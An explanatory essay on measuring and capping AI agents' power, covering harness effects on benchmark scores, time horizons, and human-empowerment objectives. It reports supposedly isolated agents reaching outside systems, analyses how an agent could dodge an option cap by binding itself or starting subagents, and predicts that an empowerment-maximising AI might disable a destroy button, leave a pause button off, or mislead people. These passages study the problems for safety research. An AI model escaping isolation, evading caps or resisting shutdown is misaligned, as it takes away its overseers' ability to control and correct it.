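A stronger example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI system must work out for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two *harnesses*, the software that passes information to and from a model. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows scores and costs at three of the six reasoning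 settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The better results cost less, and the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games both harnesses solved. A $20,000 spending cap would have prevented every Standard-harness run but allowed the two best runs in the table. These scores measure skill at closed puzzle games, not power in the world, but they show that what a model can achieve may change greatly while its money and compute stay the same or fall.

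In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a gain similar to Astra's for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. That is nearly a fivefold gain, not a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

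Testers can't allow for this by adding a fixed margin, because a harness may help on one task but not another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### When the tests are too easy

A score of 99.9% also doesn't show how much harder a game the model could have solved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had this problem with its *time horizons*. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

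Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks let the tests measure more capable models, but the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving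 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold safety margin would be much less cautious at 3 minutes than at 30.

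Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that extrapolating from horizons greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks a model can complete. If so, a cap based on horizons would be stricter than it seems for ordinary work. But these data show what agents usually manage, and a cap may also have to prevent tasks that an agent completes only one time in a hundred. A 50% horizon doesn't give the length of those tasks.

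### What an estimate should report

Testing can give a lower bound on what an agent could achieve. The upper bound has to come from something that limits the agent however capable it is, such as a bank that won't release more than a fixed sum or a computer with no network connection. The upper bound is only as reliable as that barrier. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a July evaluation had reached an outside company's systems.

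A defensible estimate would therefore have to report:

- the goals and their weights, the discount factor, and the outcomes and actions included in the model
- the model version, prompt, memory, harness, tools and spending limit in each test, and how hard the testers tried to improve on them
- the most the agent achieved, including rare successes, and whether any tasks remained too hard for it
- an upper bound, with each barrier it relies on and the evidence that the barrier holds
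- the changes that would make the estimate out of date, such as a new harness or a new supplier

Suppose testers get an agent to complete each of projects 1 to 5, and barriers they trust rule out projects 9 and 10. They don't know whether it could complete projects 6 to 8. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is then between 0.83, for five projects, and 0.89, for eight. The agent exceeds a cap of 0.80 and meets a cap of 0.90, but the testers can't tell whether it meets a cap of 0.85. If it could complete even one of the three uncertain projects, its POWER would be at least 0.86, so the operator should treat the agent as over that cap until further barriers rule out all three.

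## When options are given up or passed to others

A cap on an agent's options can fail to limit what happens even when those options are measured correctly. The measurement covers what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, raised this objection against attainable utility preservation, Turner's penalty on changes in what an agent can attain. The objection also applies to a cap.

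Suppose an agent has 10 units of cash and orders compute that takes 100 steps to arrive. With γ = 0.99 and independent uniform rewards, its POWER starts at 0.65 and, if it keeps its options open, passes a ceiling of 0.80 30 steps before the compute arrives. But suppose the agent wants project 8 and signs an irrevocable contract to use the compute only for that project. It then has no choices left, so its POWER falls to 0.50 and stays there until project 8 is complete. The agent therefore gets the project it wanted without ever exceeding the ceiling.

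The agent gave up only nine projects it didn't want. This evades a limit on the average over many goals because the abandoned projects pull the average down. A higher discount factor would catch the agent earlier, since at γ = 0.999 its reading is already 0.87 before it signs the contract. A separate limit on project 8 would also catch it, because the contract doesn't make project 8 any less attainable.

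An agent can also leave the work to another system. In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot receives a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty for becoming more able to reach a red button than it would have been had it never acted. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, and the route that avoids the penalty takes 28 steps. A second robot, once it is running, can take the short route in 9 steps without triggering the penalty, because the penalty depends only on how quickly the first robot could reach the red button. Armstrong adds that the first robot could take the short route itself without a penalty if it could make itself unable to turn while walking.

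This is the convertibility problem again. The cap limits the agent's own options, but not the results it has already settled or the options of other systems. An agent that can exchange its own options for either is in much the same position as an agent with a compute cap and plenty of cash.

### Gains, losses and baselines

How well the evasion works depends on what the penalty counts and what it compares the agent with. The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with idling for one step, is the easiest to evade. Under this baseline, an agent that idles incurs no penalty, no matter what a system it started earlier is doing. Only the steps that started that system could be penalized, and Armstrong gives cases in which they aren't, which leaves the system with no restrictions.

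The inaction baseline, which compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, is harder to evade. If the penalty counts gains, the agent has to give up control of the second system, because anything it could order that system to do counts among its own options. The second system must also avoid producing the results that the auxiliary goals reward. The limit therefore weakens from a rule against becoming able to produce those results to a rule against producing them.

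A penalty on lost options still works when an agent passes its options to others. If the agent gives its only means of movement to a system it doesn't control, it loses options and the penalty applies. The penalty doesn't stop the agent from building a system that obeys it, because that extends the agent's options.

If the penalty counts both gains and losses, the agent needs some control over the second system but not too much. Armstrong compares this to limiting the cash he carries. He could keep the amount low by spending or dropping it, while carrying a bank card that lets him withdraw more at any time. An option cap would count the card if its model included a trip to the cash machine, but it could miss the card if another system decided when to release the money.

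Armstrong expects that a capable agent could often satisfy all these constraints at once, though a large set of auxiliary goals would make this harder. He gives worked examples for small worlds, and for larger ones he argues partly that a more capable agent has more actions to choose from. The agent also only needs to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it.

The pattern is a problem for an option cap, which has to limit gains. Armstrong concludes that the loophole undermines the purpose of attainable utility preservation much more than the purpose of relative reachability, which is to stop an agent from closing off states.

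### Removing the motive

Turner replied that an agent would have no reason to use the loophole if the penalty measured its ability to achieve its own objective, because a second system that limited this ability would also limit how well the agent achieved the objective. He accepted that an agent might still build such a system to smooth out small changes in the measurement.

Armstrong answered that the agent could still exploit the way the formula measures inaction. Suppose a contractor is already working on project 10, which is the agent's objective. The agent can idle without penalty until the project is finished. Armstrong argued that the agent could also arrange the earlier steps so that pausing was worth as much as continuing, which would remove the penalty for those steps too.

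Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether a different design would remove the incentive. He expected a solution because earlier objections to his method had turned out to come from design choices that could be fixed. But he acknowledged that this objection had survived all his other corrections, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix. His formula removes the difference between the test goal and the agent's real goal, but not the difference between doing nothing and having no effect.

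### Counting several agents together

The operator could instead include the second system's options in the reading, but would first have to identify that system. Armstrong asks what the formula should do if the agent sets a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn. But a robot with a fixed program can't turn from its path either, because the program determines that path just as momentum determines the boulder's.

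A commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with idling and simply penalizing the agent for how much it can attain. The commenter thought this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at achieving the auxiliary goals. The formula doesn't distinguish a helpful person from a system the agent has built. A ceiling could have the same effect. If a customer's offer of 6 units of cash would put the agent over its limit, the agent has a reason to prevent the offer.

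Even when everyone agrees which agents there are, each one's power depends on what the others do. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games in which several players act at once. Each player i has a goal t<sub>i</sub>, drawn at random, and a strategy for choosing an action given that goal. A player's POWER is the most reward it could expect if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over its possible goals:

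$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i})\mid t_i,\sigma_{-i}\big]\Big]$$

Here σ is the full set of strategies, σ<sub>−i</sub> is everyone's strategy except player i's, and a<sub>−i</sub> is the actions those strategies produce.

His main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The sum of the players' POWER is at least that total, because each player's POWER is at least the reward that player gets from its current strategy. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy.

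Rock-paper-scissors shows why the sum can be larger. A win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the two players' rewards always add up to 1. If both always choose rock, either could switch to paper and win, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random, neither can average more than 0.5, and the sum is 1. As the players improve, they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer in this way as agents become more capable.

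The sum is a poor basis for a cap because it counts two victories when only one can happen. When agents cooperate, however, their individual readings can be too low. Suppose two agents have 5 units of compute each, so that each can complete projects 1 to 5 and has a POWER of 0.83, which meets a cap of 0.85. If they pooled their compute, they could complete any of the ten projects, for a POWER of 0.91. But as long as each agent's strategy is to keep its compute, neither reading includes projects 6 to 10.

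Stavrianos also suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as it would have if it controlled everyone. This can't hold for all strategies. If the two agents with 5 units both want project 10 but keep their compute, neither can complete it alone, and each has a POWER of 0 for that goal.

An operator could treat the group as one agent that chooses everyone's actions. That gives the correct reading of 0.91 for the pair, and if the agents wouldn't cooperate, the reading is too high rather than too low. But the operator still has to decide who is in the group. A group that includes every supplier and employee who might help could do nearly anything, so its reading would exceed any useful cap.

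The number of options an agent has also doesn't determine how much other people lose from its presence. In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris reports experiments with a simulated human and an AI agent in a gridworld. The human learned first, alone, and the AI then learned its best response. In positions that gave the AI more options, the human tended to have less POWER when their goals were unrelated, but had more when their goals were identical. Harris limits the finding about unrelated goals to the settings tested. Still, it suggests measuring people's options directly instead of the agent's. That measure would count a loss to people whether it was caused by the agent, a contractor or an object such as a boulder.

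### A measure of people's power

Such a measure can miss harm to people whose options it leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's effective empowerment, the information that the user's actions carry about later states. Depending on the conditions, a bystander had less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated gridworlds than with an assistant following a reference policy, such as acting at random. The assistants had no goal of harming anyone, but they could push or move boxes, and sometimes the best way to clear the user's path left the bystander with less influence.

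Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed giving an AI system the objective of increasing the power of everyone it affects. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives much of the formula from axioms. It begins with one person, h, and one goal, g, which is a set of states such as those in which project 2 is complete. The person's ability to attain the goal is

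$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in g\\ 0 & \text{if } s\notin g \text{ and } s \text{ is final}\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The expected value is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. It depends on how someone with that goal would actually behave, and on what other people and the AI will do. Unlike optimal value, it therefore barely counts what a person could achieve only with a password they don't know.

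The next formula combines all of a person's possible goals into a number of bits:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Without the discount for delay, a person who can reliably complete any of projects 1 to 4 has 2 bits of power, and one who can reliably complete any of the ten has 3.3. The exponent ζ must be above 1, which makes reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who can attempt any of four projects with an even chance of success has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person has log<sub>2</sub> k bits if they can choose among k outcomes, and −log<sub>2</sub> k if chance picks one of the k whatever they do.

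Two axioms largely determine this formula. One requires that reducing every goal's attainability by the same factor not change which situation ranks higher, which leads to a fixed exponent. The other requires that power over two unconnected parts of life add up, which leads to the logarithm.

### Combining people and times

An AI system could raise average power by giving a great deal to a few people. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham combine people's power as follows:

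$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The positive parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, the total is the same but P falls to 0.68. If one has 0 bits, P can't rise above 0 however powerful the other becomes.

The last step combines power at different times and averages over uncertainty:

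$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\bigg(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\bigg)^{\rho}\Bigg]$$

Here γ<sub>r</sub> is the AI's discount factor. A positive η favours steady power over power that rises and falls, so that the AI doesn't leave people powerless now to give them more power later. A positive ρ gives the AI a reason to reduce uncertainty, and ρ = 1 allows a computer to calculate L one step at a time, much as it calculates optimal value. The AI chooses actions with a higher expected L more often, but not always, because the metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power and maximizing it could damage them.

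Heitzig and Potham describe the metric as protecting a person's last bit of choice. In the 2025 paper they set ξ to 1. At that value, reducing someone from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any increase in power for one other person who already has at least 1 bit, but increases for two such people can make up for it. For example, if three people have two options each, and the AI leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two five options each, P rises. According to the later paper, increases for k other people who start with 1 bit each can never make up for the loss if k is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1. Protecting one person's last choice against gains for eight billion such people would take a ξ of about 33.

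### How such a system would behave

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld. A locked door separated a simulated person from their goal, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know the person's goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test shows that a robot can learn several steps of useful help from this objective. It doesn't test how the formula trades one person's power against another's, because the gridworld had only one person.

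The other behaviour comes from calculations in toy models and informal argument. An AI that follows the metric would limit how many options it offers, because people make mistakes when they have too many. If β measures how reliably a person picks the best option, the ideal number of options is about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), or roughly six for β = 2 and ζ = 2. The AI would also ask people to confirm orders. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ<sub>h</sub> is 0.99, one confirmation raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly.

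The AI would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to people. These commitments would help people plan, because they would know what the AI will do when they give an order, whereas Armstrong's agent restricts itself to lower a reading. The model in the 2025 version assumes that people expect the worst action the AI has not ruled out, so the AI has a strong reason to rule out bad ones.

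Other predictions are less welcome. An AI doing research might share all its findings and still gain more power than people do, because only it can understand some of those findings. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

The AI would usually leave a pause button working, but not if it thought its help was valuable enough. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the AI raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and it leaves the button on only if the chance that the person presses it at any step is below about one in eleven. This threshold seems too high because the calculation raises the number of bits to a power, while the metric raises 2 to a power that depends on the number of bits. With the metric as defined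 and ξη = 1, the threshold is about one in a thousand. If the AI's help were worth only 1 bit, it would always leave the button on.

So an AI with this objective could keep gaining options of its own, and could resist the people responsible for it, as long as the metric showed that people were better off. Heitzig and Potham also describe a version closer to a cap, in which the AI pursues some other task but may take an action only if

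$$\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\big]\ \ge\ \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

The right-hand side is the value of keeping people's combined power at its present level forever. The constraint sets a minimum on people's options instead of a maximum on the agent's. As with a maximum, there may be situations where no action satisfies it.

A floor also doesn't count dangerous abilities that the AI isn't expected to use, because the formula for C uses the AI's expected policy. If project 8 would cause a disaster and the AI gains the means to complete it, the metric doesn't change as long as the model predicts that the AI will leave project 8 alone. An option cap is meant for cases where that prediction might be wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest a safeguard, intended mainly to reduce people's dependence on the AI, in which the model includes a small chance that the AI breaks down or starts working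 to reduce human power. With that chance included, gaining the means to complete project 8 would lower the metric. But the designer would then have to estimate what the AI could do if it turned against people, which is close to the estimate that an option cap requires.

### Which human goals count

Both papers aim to avoid guessing what people want. The formula counts every goal in a given set equally, and the set has to be wide enough that every state satisfies at least one goal. Heitzig and Potham call this approach goal-agnostic. It protects people whose goals the AI has misunderstood or whose goals change later.

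However, counting goals equally makes measured power depend on how the designer divides them. If the designer splits project 4 into seven variants, a person who can complete projects 1 to 4 goes from 2 bits of power to 3.3 without being able to do anything new. Equal counting also lets trivial goals replace important ones. Suppose a person can reliably see a doctor, visit a friend, read a book or paint a wall blue. If an AI system takes away the doctor and adds two more colours of paint, the person has five options instead of four, and their power rises from 2 bits to 2.3. The inequality formula doesn't prevent this, because it protects people with few options regardless of which options they have.

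Heitzig and Potham recognise part of this problem. They warn that the choice of goals can distort the metric if some goals come in more variations than others or are much broader, and that someone could manipulate the list. Their alternative is to treat each state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list, but the count then depends on how the designer describes the world. If the description records the colour of a wall in fine detail and health only as "well" or "ill", the metric will give more weight to the wall's colour than to health.

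Equal counting also affects how the metric measures danger. The model predicts what other people will do by averaging over all their possible goals. If there are ten goals and one is to complete a disastrous project 8, the model gives every person a one in ten chance of wanting it. Splitting the harmless projects into 99 variants would reduce that chance to one in a hundred, although nobody would have become less likely to cause a disaster. The AI would then have less reason to keep the means for project 8 away from people.

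Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts with no view of people's goals, gradually learns which are likely, and weights them by probability instead of counting them equally. If the AI learned that people care more about their doctor than about a colour of paint, the doctor could then count for much more. But if the AI became nearly certain that someone wanted only project 2, taking away the other nine projects would barely affect that person's measured power. The designers would have to decide how quickly the AI learns people's goals, how quickly it forgets them, and how much weight to keep on goals that nobody has expressed yet.
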